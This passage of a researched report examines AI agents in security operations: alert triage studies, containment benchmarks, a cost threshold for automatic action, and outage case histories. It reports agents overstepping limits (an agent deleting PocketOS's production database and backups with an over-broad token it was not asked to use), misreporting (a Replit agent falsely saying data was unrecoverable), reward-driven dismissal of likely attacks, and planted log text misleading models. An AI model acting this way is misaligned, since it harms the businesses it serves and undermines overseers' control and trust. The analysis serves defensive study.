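The models' stated confidence was a weak guide to their mistakes. Canale measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a model that always answered 50% would score 0.25. Flash-lite scored 0.25 and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. Trusting a model only when it is confident is therefore of limited help. The limits in the table allowed flash-lite to close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below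 0.9. They recovered six of the 17 lost attacks but let through 4.6 more false alerts a day.

### A policy that decides before the model

The pipeline that Canale recommends leaves the model fewer decisions. Rare, severe signals and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. The model judges the rest and may close an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The pipeline also passes risk between linked people and machines, so one attack tends to raise several alerts.

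Over three two-day runs, this pipeline detected 127 of 209 attacks (61%). Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, so its judgement could affect only the other 25. With Gemini 4 as the model, all 25 also reached analysts, and false alerts fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The model closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each time another alert about the same attack stayed open.

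Twenty-five attacks are too few to show that the model is safe. If it lost one such attack in ten on average, it would still have a 7% chance of losing none of 25 (0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07). After fixing the design, Canale generated three more runs, in which Gemini 4 lost four of the 128 attacks that the detectors had found. The pipeline as a whole kept 57% of the attacks, again with 5.8 false alerts a day.

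Better alerts improved the results more than the limits on the model did. In one run, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks when its alerts came from the simpler risk scores and 67% when they came from the scores that follow links, with the same number of false alerts. Without the limits on what it could close, the model would have missed four more attacks across the first three runs.

### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

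The 61% also depends on which attacks the simulation contains. Canale tuned the detection rules after writing 16 of the 26 attack types, then added the other ten. In the first three runs, the pipeline detected 113 of the 128 attacks from the earlier types (88%) but 14 of the 81 from the later types (17%). In the fresh runs, the rates were 84% and 19%. Gemini 4 didn't change the 17%, because it judges alerts and so can't detect an attack that raised none.

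A real company's detection rate would depend on how many of its intruders use methods that its rules already cover. Some of the later attack types copied data in bulk and left traces in only one log, where no rule checked the volume. After seeing this gap, Canale added a baseline for the volume, as a SOC might after suffering such an attack, and the pipeline's detection rate rose from 61% to 69%.

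A model that he trained specifically to judge alerts also misjudged unfamiliar attacks. He trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, on labelled alerts that excluded the ten later attack types. It then wrongly closed 36% of 83 alerts about attacks of those types. Next he trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a formula rewards the good ones. After each of six such runs, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of the alerts.

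The reward formula may be to blame. For closing an alert, the model earned 1 point if the alert was false and lost 1 if it was an attack. For sending an alert to an analyst, it earned nothing if the alert was false and 0.5 if it was an attack. If p is the chance that an alert is an attack, the average rewards are:

closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to an analyst: 0.5p

Closing an alert has the higher expected reward whenever p, the probability of an attack, is below 0.4, so the model maximised its reward by dismissing an alert that had a 39% chance of being an attack. A fivefold penalty for closing an attack lowers the threshold to about 15%. When Canale tried this, wrong closures fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in another, and he treats the reward as an unproven explanation for them. With a second round of ordinary training on labelled examples instead of reinforcement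 learning, wrong closures were only 13%.

### Evidence that the attacker can write

Canale also measured how often an attacker could mislead the models through text that they read, such as the name of the attacker's own program. Fixed instructions to the model hardly ever worked, but an attacker who could adapt the text was more successful:

| Model | Attacks it closed without any manipulation | Of the rest, closed after one attempt | Closed after further attempts | The same, with limits on closing |
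|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 22% | 56% within eight | 30% |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% within four | 8% |

More than 80% of the manipulation attempts led the model to classify the activity as malicious, so manipulation was risky for the attacker. He tried to hide seven attacks from the full pipeline and failed each time. Twice he got an alert closed, but another alert about the same attack remained. Gemini 4 had already missed an eighth attack without any manipulation, because it changed its verdict when it assessed the attack's only alert a second time.

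Seven attacks are a small sample, and the simulated attacker was a small model with a limited budget. A more capable attacker might well do better. Canale cites work that Karanjai and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, in which text planted in logs succeeded against language models up to 88% of the time.

### From verdicts to containment

Canale simulated the response to the same 73 attacks to see what would happen if the software acted on its verdicts. He compared an automatic policy with an analyst who reviews every alert after a random delay based on working hours. The automatic policy isolates the account or machine at once if the verdict is "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8, and closes the alert if the verdict is "benign". It sends anything else to an analyst. A stricter version acts only at a confidence of at least 0.95.

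| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Reviews by analysts per day | Automatic actions per day | Wrongful automatic actions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst reviews every alert | 32 of 73 | 28.7 minutes | 76 | None | None |
| Automatic at 0.8 | 17 of 73 | 8.9 minutes | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Automatic at 0.95 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 14 | 1.3 |

The automatic policy was about three times as fast but contained only about half as many attacks. It contained fewer because it also let the software close alerts, not because it was fast. Of 76 alerts a day, the software acted on 16, passed 6 to an analyst and closed the other 54, some of which concerned real attacks. An analyst who reviews every alert eventually gets to those attacks, but under the automatic policy nobody reviews the alerts the software has closed.

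A SOC could let software contain what it judges malicious and send everything else to analysts, who would do about 60 reviews a day. This would keep the quick containments and prevent the software from dismissing an attack by mistake. Canale did not test this combination. His alert counts match flash-lite's triage results, so his experiment apparently used the smaller model without the limits on closing alerts. Gemini 4 might have contained more.

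The two median times cover different attacks, so the comparison is less direct than it looks. The 8.9 minutes applies only to the 17 attacks that the software recognised with confidence, which may have been easier to detect early. The experiment, as described, also includes a delay for the analyst but no chance of misjudging an alert, so the figure of 32 probably overstates how well people would do.

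Two of the 16 daily actions hit innocent activity, for example by isolating an engineer in the middle of an outage. Over the day and a half, three of 24 containments were wrong, compared with two of 21 under the stricter policy. Raising the threshold prevented one mistake and gave up two correct actions, which gives a SOC little basis for choosing a threshold. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases with high confidence and a small blast radius.

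### Simulated logs and real ones

All of the results with language models come from Canale's own simulator, which favours his design because every system in it keeps a log and complete tables link each device and account to its owner. Canale also ran his detectors and risk scores, without the language models, on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where testers had attacked the network. With a limit of 100 false alerts a day, the software detected the testers in only one alert, whose evidence related to 19 of the 169 hostile cases. On recordings of one machine, supplied by the American military research agency DARPA, it found none of the three labelled attacks with a limit of ten false alerts a day.

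Each of these datasets comes from one kind of source, so the software had little to link. A company that collects many kinds of log should get better results, but nothing in the real data supports the 61%.

The simulated company also faces far more attacks than a real one, about 49 a day for 200 people. At 5.8 false alerts a day, a company with one detectable attack a month would see about 174 false alerts for each real attack, which is the problem Axelsson described. With a limit of ten false alerts a day, one version of the pipeline found 62% of attacks at the company's original size, but only 32% when Canale made the company ten times larger.

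### Tests of investigation

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested agents by replaying recorded logs of a four-day attack rather than using a simulated company. Given one alert at a time, each agent had to search the logs itself and then dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. Agents organised in five common ways, all with the same underlying model, missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

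Many of the errors came from the way the agents treated evidence. When searches returned nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result may mean only that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Having agents review their own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. One review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The agents also ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, even though nobody may look at a dismissed alert again.

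Tsegai and colleagues designed an alternative, AIDA, which divides the decision among separate agents. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a proposed decision. Another, which does not share the first agent's reasoning, looks for reasons to reject it. A judge then decides or asks for more evidence, requiring more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the common approaches. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals without overturning a right one.

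The 3.1% is less impressive given the alerts used in the experiment. Two rules about web-server errors had raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and escalated no harmless ones, slightly better than AIDA. Nearly all the attack alerts also came from scans for weaknesses, which some SOCs might reasonably dismiss as failed attempts, and only two concerned an intruder gaining extra privileges. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often AIDA would be right in a working SOC, though it is good evidence that the way an agent is organised matters.

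A missed alert also matters less here than a lost attack does in Canale's results. All 225 alerts came from the same four-day attack, and the best of the common approaches escalated about 134 of them, so an analyst would have had many chances to notice the attack.

Agents seem to do worse when they have no alert to start from. An updated version of *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a 2026 benchmark in which agents had to find the times of malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints, and reports that the leading models failed badly. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a paper on the cost and performance of security agents, cites a threat-hunting test that matches this description, *Cyber defense benchmark* by Kumar and colleagues.

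### Tests of action

An agent can identify an intruder correctly and still cut off the wrong machine. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four models control of the response to simulated attacks. In each of 40 episodes, an intruder began with a phishing email and advanced towards stealing data. The agent had 15 steps to read logs and emails, isolate machines, block internet domains or reset accounts.

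| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrongful containment | Average step of first containment | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence about the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% |

All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they usually contained something legitimate as well. Barnes concludes that the models could detect threats but lacked restraint, and singles out Sonnet 4.5 as the most restrained. But much of its advantage came from episodes in which it contained nothing. Among episodes in which a model contained something, the share with a wrongful containment was 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 72% for Sonnet 4.5, 77% for Gemini 3 and 83% for GPT-5.2. Sonnet 4.5 waited more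 than six steps longer than GPT-5.2 and was only somewhat more accurate when it acted.

About three in ten of the agents' containment actions were wrongful, compared with one in eight in Canale's experiment. The difference may be partly because these agents chose their targets freely, while Canale's software could isolate only the account or machine that the alert was about.

Some of the evidence in the episodes contained text designed to mislead the agent. Barnes counted an attack as successful when the agent's command included a detail, such as a machine name, that appeared only in that text. Crude versions of the text succeeded in at most 7% of episodes, but versions that fitted the context succeeded in 15% to 25%. An attacker who can influence an agent that can take containment actions might therefore use it to shut down a legitimate service.

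The test's overall score doesn't reflect most of this. It deducts little for wrongful containment and nothing for letting the intruder continue. Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, although it had the fewest episodes with a wrongful containment. Barnes warns against using the score alone to decide whether to deploy an agent. His results come from a simulator with a narrow range of attacks and have no human baseline, and newer models may show more restraint. Every episode also includes a real intruder, so the test can't measure how often an agent would contain something after a false alarm, although false alarms are more common than real intrusions in a SOC.

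The agent in Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, plans a whole recovery. It reads the logs of a recorded incident and estimates which of six goals have been reached, from containing the attack to restoring service. Then it proposes three possible actions, simulates three recoveries from each and picks the action with the best expected result. If the next alerts differ from those it predicted, it revises its estimate of the intruder's tactics.

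Gao and colleagues report recovery up to 23% faster than with three leading models, but they did not carry out the plans or measure recovery in minutes. Instead, they count each action as one unit of time, whether it isolates a machine or rebuilds it. An action that GPT-5.2 classes as superfluous counts as two, and a plan that fails counts as 20. GPT-5.2 also helps the agent revise its guesses, so it helps make the plans it assesses. Planning five actions took 20 minutes on average, two and a half times as long as the Amazon intruder needed to become an administrator.

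Research on such agents has concentrated on what they can do. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. They note that success at a task doesn't show whether an agent used the evidence faithfully or stayed within its permissions. Barnes takes a step towards measuring this by reporting the share of actions that followed a check of trusted evidence.

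None of these experiments tested software on containing a real intrusion in a working cloud account. They also don't show whether analysts judge alerts better with AI than without it. Canale's response experiment comes closest to comparing software with people, but it simulates the person only as a delay.

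## When is acting at once better than waiting for approval?

In Canale's simulation, automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 for an analyst, but it sometimes contained legitimate activity. Whether acting at once is better depends on how likely the alert is to be real and how much harm a delay and a mistake would each cause.

### The rule

Let p be the probability that the alert is a real attack, D the expected damage avoided by acting now instead of after approval, and C the cost of a wrongful containment. Acting at once costs (1 − p)C on average, because the company pays C only if the alert is false. Waiting costs pD on average. So acting at once is better if

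pD > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C/(C + D)

If acting on a false alert does as much harm as waiting on a real one, the software should act on any alert that is more likely real than not. If waiting does ten times as much harm, it should act whenever p, the probability that the alert is real, is above 1/11, or about 0.09. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) use the same formula and ten-to-one ratio in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* to decide when an alert should go to an analyst. They propose the formula as a replacement for fixed cut-offs such as 0.5, which don't account for the difference in harm.

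Suppose breakout times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 29 minutes. An intruder who hasn't moved yet then has the same chance of moving in the next minute, however long he has already waited. The chance that he has moved by minute t is 1 − e^(−t/29), which is 26% by minute 8.9 and 63% by minute 28.7. Suppose also that a breakout costs the company $500,000 and that an intruder who is stopped earlier does no damage. Acting at minute 8.9 instead of minute 28.7 lowers the chance of a breakout by about 36 percentage points, so D is about $182,000.

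Suppose that wrongly isolating an employee's laptop costs $20,000 in lost work. The threshold is 20,000 ÷ 202,000, or about 0.10, so the software should isolate the laptop even if the alert is probably false, as long as the chance that it is real is above 10%. Wrongly cutting off a production database might cost $2 million, which would raise the threshold to about 0.92.

The dollar amounts are invented, and the calculation treats two medians from a simulation as fixed delays. It also assumes that the analyst always judges correctly and that her time is free. But it shows that the laptop's threshold depends heavily on her speed. If she could respond by minute 15, D would fall to about $70,000 and the threshold would rise to 0.22. If she needed two hours at night, D would be about $360,000 and the threshold 0.05, so a SOC might reasonably give its software more freedom at night. By contrast,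 the database's threshold would still be 0.84 even if no analyst ever came.

Many alerts will be well above the 0.10 threshold, so fewer than nine in ten isolated laptops would be uncompromised. However, most raw alerts may fall below it. At the company in the base-rate example, just under 1% of alerts were real, so under this rule a laptop could not be isolated on a single alert with no other evidence.

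### A worked case from two casinos

In *From Reconnaissance to Response*, Hossain and Calboreanu (2026) calculate a threshold from the 2023 attacks on the casino companies MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. They estimate the loss from a successful attack at $92.58 million and the attacker's chance of success at 0.739, for an expected loss of $68.4 million. The threshold is 0.219 if containment costs $15 million and 0.657 if it costs $45 million.

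Their formula is C/D because they compare containment with doing nothing. Containment interrupts the business even when the attack is real, so they count the interruption whether or not it is. When the alternative is waiting for approval, the analyst will isolate the same systems a little later if the attack is real, so a real attack leads to the interruption whether or not the software waits. The threshold is then C/(C + D), which gives 0.18 and 0.40 on the same figures. The choice of formula matters most for expensive actions, since under C/D the software may never act if containment costs more than the expected loss.

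The inputs are rough. The $15 million is the ransom that Caesars reportedly paid, not the cost of isolating systems. MGM refused to pay and shut down its systems by hand, and Hossain and Calboreanu attribute its losses of more than $100 million to that shutdown. Their estimate of attack damage therefore includes much of the damage caused by containment, which makes early containment look better than it should.

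The probability is just as sensitive to its inputs. Hossain and Calboreanu assume a 2% chance that a serious attack is under way on any given day. One alert from a detector that catches 90% of attacks and misfires 3% of the time raises this to 38%, well above the threshold of 0.219, so the software isolates the network. But they also estimate 0.84 successful attacks a year, which is a 0.23% chance of one starting on a given day. If the calculation starts from 0.23% instead of 2%, the same alert raises the probability to only about 6%, and the software should wait.

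### What the rule leaves out

The rule works only if p is a real probability, so that about 90% of the alerts scored 0.9 turn out to be attacks. The scores that software reports often aren't. Every model that Canale trained himself gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, because all of its training examples contained that number. Whenever such a model labelled an alert malicious, the rule would isolate the laptop but not cut off the database, whatever the evidence. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that when models were at least 80% confident in their code, it was secure far less than 80% of the time.

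Overconfidence does less harm when the threshold is low. If the software reports a probability of 0.9 and the true probability is 0.5, isolating the laptop is still right. For the database, the decision can depend on the difference between 0.90 and 0.95, which is hard to measure. The two mistakes among 21 containments under Canale's 0.95 limit are too few to prove the software overconfident, but enough to make it risky to rely on the second decimal place. Chowdhury and Tanvir correct a model's scores statistically before comparing them with the threshold. This correction requires a record of earlier alerts and their true causes.

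The rule also applies to each action separately. Suppose the software misclassifies a routine update as malicious and isolates 5,000 laptops. Each isolation might pass the test, yet this one mistake would cost the company $100 million. The cost would probably be higher, because the engineers who could undo the isolations might be cut off too.

A second model can catch such a mistake only if it errs on different alerts. If two models are each wrong on 5% of alerts, both are wrong on 0.25% when their errors are independent, but on 5% when they err on the same alerts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that models with similar training data will tend to share mistakes. It cites an experiment in which combining five program-writing models brought less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed.

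Errors can also build on one another when an agent's next step relies on its last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts this into a simple model of the average cost per action:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

In this model, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β is how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread (β = 0), the company should review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when h is smaller. If β is 1.5, it should leave 78% of actions unreviewed when h is about 0.3 times c, 8% when h is 0.8 times c, and none when h exceeds c. These numbers are only illustrative, but when errors spread, it can be worth reviewing some actions that seem too minor to review individually.

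Money is a poor measure of harm that nobody can undo. A 1% chance of losing $20 million has the same average cost as a certain loss of $200,000, but only the first might close the company. Approval doesn't remove this risk. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. It may also be hard to tell in advance which actions can be undone. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) initially let the defending side remove user accounts from the test network. The simulated attacker usually took over the root account, and removing that account broke the machine.

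Finally, waiting can improve the decision because more evidence arrives. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) simulated alarms at oilfields under 144 sets of costs, and waiting six hours before deciding was cheapest in 113 of them. But the simulation assigned no cost to waiting. Deciding at once became better if an attack did more than roughly 0.4% to 0.8% of its total damage per hour. In the breakout example, 87% of the expected damage comes in the first hour, so a six-hour wait would be far too long. Searching for ten more seconds at minute 8.9 would cost only about $2,100 if the attack were real, which could be well worth paying before cutting off a database.

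### Attackers who want to trigger containment

Innocent activity can trigger a false alert by looking suspicious, but an attacker might also trigger one deliberately. If he can make a legitimate machine look compromised, the defender's software will shut it down. Websites that lock an account after several wrong passwords have a smaller version of this problem, because anyone can lock out another user by entering wrong passwords. An attacker can gain more from a false alert when the software is allowed to shut down more systems.

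This makes the estimate of p less reliable. A type of alert that was right 95% of the time last year may be wrong every time once an attacker learns to trigger it, and attackers have the most reason to do so where C is largest. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, warns that falsified signals from a single source can steer an agent's diagnosis and response. It recommends checking them against independent measurements.

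*SecODD* (2026) reaches similar advice from a hypothetical accident. An agent sees mass file renaming on a critical server, mistakes it for ransomware and isolates the machine, but the cause is an approved data migration, and customers lose their service. The paper proposes requiring two independent signs of ransomware, reducing the agent's authority when it lacks information about planned changes, and suspending that authority after repeated false positives on the same kind of critical system. Requiring two signs would also hinder an attacker who couldn't fake both. But suspension could help an attacker, who could provoke false alarms until the SOC switched containment off and then begin the real attack.

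### Authority graded by consequence

When a mistake costs little, a rough estimate of p is enough to justify acting. As C grows, the threshold approaches 1, where small errors in p matter most. A SOC can therefore set the software's authority separately for each action. The table uses invented costs and, for simplicity, the same D of $182,000 throughout.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Threshold for p | Can the SOC undo it? | Reasonable authority |
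|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address for an hour | $1,000 | 0.005 | It ends by itself | Act freely |
| Isolate one laptop | $20,000 | 0.10 | Yes | Act, and inform an analyst |
| Disable a key that the checkout may use | $200,000 | 0.52 | Yes, but not the lost sales | Act only if someone has tested the way back; otherwise ask |
| Cut off a production database | $2 million | 0.92 | Yes, but not the lost business | Ask first |
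| Delete a production database | $20 million | 0.99 | Perhaps not | Never |

If p is 0.9, waiting for approval to cut off the database costs about $164,000 on average, while acting at once costs $200,000. Waiting is therefore better, but only by about $36,000.

Ghanem grades actions by their cost and reversibility, and also by whether a person has time to review them, whether something independent can check them, and whether an attacker can influence what the software sees. Under his scheme, software may isolate a production machine without a person's approval only if someone has tested a way to restore the machine automatically. The scheme always requires a person to decide whether to retrain the detection model, because an attacker may have shaped the new data.

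A less disruptive action can lower the threshold more than better detection would. Suppose the software blocked only the database's connections to unfamiliar addresses. If a mistake then cost $100,000 and the block prevented half the damage, the threshold would fall from 0.92 to 0.52.

Setting these limits is partly a business decision. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at Dariel, told IT-Online that an organisation's leaders should say which processes must not be interrupted. For the others, they might accept having to reverse one or two percent of automatic actions by hand because they were mistakes. Canale's rate of one mistake in eight would be far too high for those leaders, but it might still be acceptable for laptops under the rule. Slankamenac also advises enforcing prohibitions through permissions. An agent that must never delete infrastructure shouldn't have permission to delete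 it, because it will probably follow a written instruction but might not.

### Does a good record justify removing the person?

PayPal's security chief, Shaun Khalfan, told a conference in March 2026 that the company had given up human-led defence in "some high-confidence use cases", according to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026). In the same article, Randall Degges of the software company Snyk proposes that a company decide when to remove the person by logging every decision its AI makes and having people review whether they would have decided the same. As agreement approaches 100%, he says, people start to feel confident about removing the human.

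Agreement between the software and a reviewer doesn't show that their decisions were correct. If an intruder plants a false explanation in the logs and it misleads both, the record shows a success. A reviewer who sees the software's verdict first may also adopt its reasoning, so Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing it. A better record would compare each decision with what later turned out to be true. This is fairly easy for wrongful containment, because the person cut off will complain, but much harder for a dismissed attack, which may never be discovered.

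Even a record of true outcomes must be long. If the software's error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the record has to be long enough that software with a rate of exactly 0.1% would have less than a 5% chance of matching it:

0.999^n < 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that automatic containment is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases requires about 3,000 cases without an error. With one error, the number rises to about 4,700. A company with one automatic containment a day would need more than eight years to collect 3,000 cases.

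Few actions need an error rate that low, because the rule requires it only when a mistake does about a thousand times as much harm as the delay. For the database, the threshold of 0.92 means the error rate must be below 8%, and 36 cases without an error would be enough to show that. But a company that cuts off a production database once a year would need 36 years to collect those cases. It can't use a good record with laptops instead, because the evidence and the harmless explanations are different. A score near 100% is therefore higher than the laptop needs, and it would mean little for the database unless it came from enough similar cases.

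The calculation also holds only if the cases are independent and future ones resemble them. If 3,000 alerts came from 20 recurring causes, the company has learned about only 20 situations. Attackers change their methods, too. One of Canale's small models wrongly closed 11% of alerts about familiar types of attack but 36% of those about unfamiliar types, so a record of familiar attacks would have made it look safer than it was.

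Removing the reviewer would also end the record that justified the removal. A company could continue the record by having people judge a random sample of the software's decisions. At 50 decisions a month, however, reaching 3,000 would take five years, and Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever the model changes.

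## What has happened when automated changes went wrong?

A company that would need eight years to measure its own software's error rate can learn something sooner from other companies' failures. Reports of wrongful containment are scarce, but cloud and security providers constantly send automated changes to huge numbers of machines and often publish minute-by-minute accounts of bad failures. Few of these failures involved AI, but they are relevant to security agents because the software had wide permissions and acted on many systems before anybody could step in.

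### CrowdStrike, July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its sensor, which runs in the kernel (the core of the operating system) on customers' Windows machines. The update was supposed to collect evidence of possible new attack techniques, but it crashed the machines.

CrowdStrike updated its sensor in two ways. It released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could stay a version or two behind. It sent detection rules separately, as data files, so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. These files were not released in stages, and customers had less control over them.

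CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a sensor version from February. A template for one family of rules defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Testing missed this partly because the test rules, and the first rules that CrowdStrike released, accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor did not need to read it. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value there. A validation program approved the rule because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

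Nobody had tried the new rule on a test machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied on a March stress test, the validation program and the success of four earlier rules. None of those four rules had used the faulty field, so their success was not evidence that the new one would work.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. This protected machines that came online later but didn't fix those that had already crashed. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed, under 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Hospitals and airlines were among the organisations disrupted. The sensor loads early in startup, to catch malicious programs that also start early, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted. These machines often couldn't download the correction, and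 somebody had to repair them by hand.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows sensors were online after nearly six days and about 99% after nearly eleven. Both percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that had recovered was smaller. CrowdStrike has since made the sensor check the length of the list. It also now tests every new rule, releases rules in stages and lets customers decide when to receive them.

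### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google's outage also began when a piece of data exposed a hidden fault. A program called Service Control checks every request to Google Cloud's control plane to confirm that the customer has permission and is within a usage quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page by one of Google's customers, reproduces the full incident report. On 29 May 2025, Google began adding a new quota check to Service Control, one region at a time. The new code ran only if a certain kind of policy was present, and none was present during the rollout, so the staged release never tested it. The code couldn't handle an empty field. Google had also left out the setting it normally uses to turn a feature on gradually, which would have exposed the fault before customers were affected.

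At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with empty fields entered the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the policy to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the policy, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. Google had built an emergency switch into the new code, and 40 minutes after the start, engineers had turned the check off everywhere. The smaller regions began to recover, but in some larger ones so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they read from. Engineers had to slow the restarts, and the region in Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reproduces an earlier Google summary that gives three hours for the whole disruption.

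The outage also disabled Google's status page, so the company posted its first notice about an hour late. Some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed at the same time. A SOC that had all its detection software there might have been unable to monitor its systems when it needed to know whether it was under attack.

### AWS, October 2025

Programs find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, through DNS, which translates names into network addresses. AWS changes these addresses often as machines join and leave, so it has automated the updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program that writes plans listing the current addresses, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, that apply the plans. The copies work independently in case one fails.

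Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one. On the night of 19 October 2025, one Enactor passed this check and was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the database's main entry point in Northern Virginia. The deletion left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

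New connections started failing immediately, at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause 50 minutes later, and customers could connect again by 2:40 a.m. But the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, until 2:20 p.m., because other AWS systems depended on the database. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had to register them all again, and there were so many that registrations expired before they were complete and went back into the queue. AWS had no procedure for this, and engineers didn't start clearing the queue until 4:14 a.m., when they limited new work and restarted some of the management machines.

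Then an automatic safeguard made matters worse. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, rely on a program that removes any machine that fails a health check. New machines were joining before their network settings had arrived, so working machines failed the check, left service and came back when they passed the next one. This switching overloaded the health-check program, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers turned the automatic failover off at 9:36 a.m., 2 hours and 44 minutes later, and the healthy machines returned. Like wrongful containment, the failover cut off working machines on bad evidence. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove through failover.

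During the outage, AWS's support site also blocked legitimate customers from their support cases for almost three hours. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond, but the system returned invalid responses instead.

### A database deleted by an AI agent

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent chose this action itself, whereas no AI chose the harmful action at CrowdStrike, Google or AWS. It ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The account comes from a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane, so it is weaker evidence than a provider's detailed incident report.

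The agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to Techzine, it ran into a problem with credentials and tried to solve it without being asked, using an access token meant for a limited purpose. In practice, the token gave broad permissions at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Railway's control plane accepted the token, as Amazon's had accepted the stolen key, and a single request deleted both the live database and the backups.

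PocketOS was out of service for 30 hours and lost significant data, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor. It is unclear how much of the loss was permanent. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the discussion on X, but that full reconstruction was expected to take weeks.

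An agent's account of the damage may also be wrong. In July 2025, a programming agent from Replit deleted production data belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, and told him that he couldn't restore the earlier version, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it by hand. Replit then separated its customers' test databases from their live ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

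### Legitimate customers shut out

Less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Railway lost its own systems when Google Cloud suspended its production account through an automated action on 19 May 2026. According to Railway's incident report, by Khanduri and De Arkland, the first failures came at 22:10 UTC and staff discovered the cause at 22:19. Railway filed an urgent request at 22:22, and Google restored access seven minutes later. In a passage quoted in *Google suspended Railway's account, taking down their entire platform for hours* (Birchler, 2026), the report gives the time of the suspension as 22:20, which can't be right if staff had already identified the suspension as the cause at 22:19.

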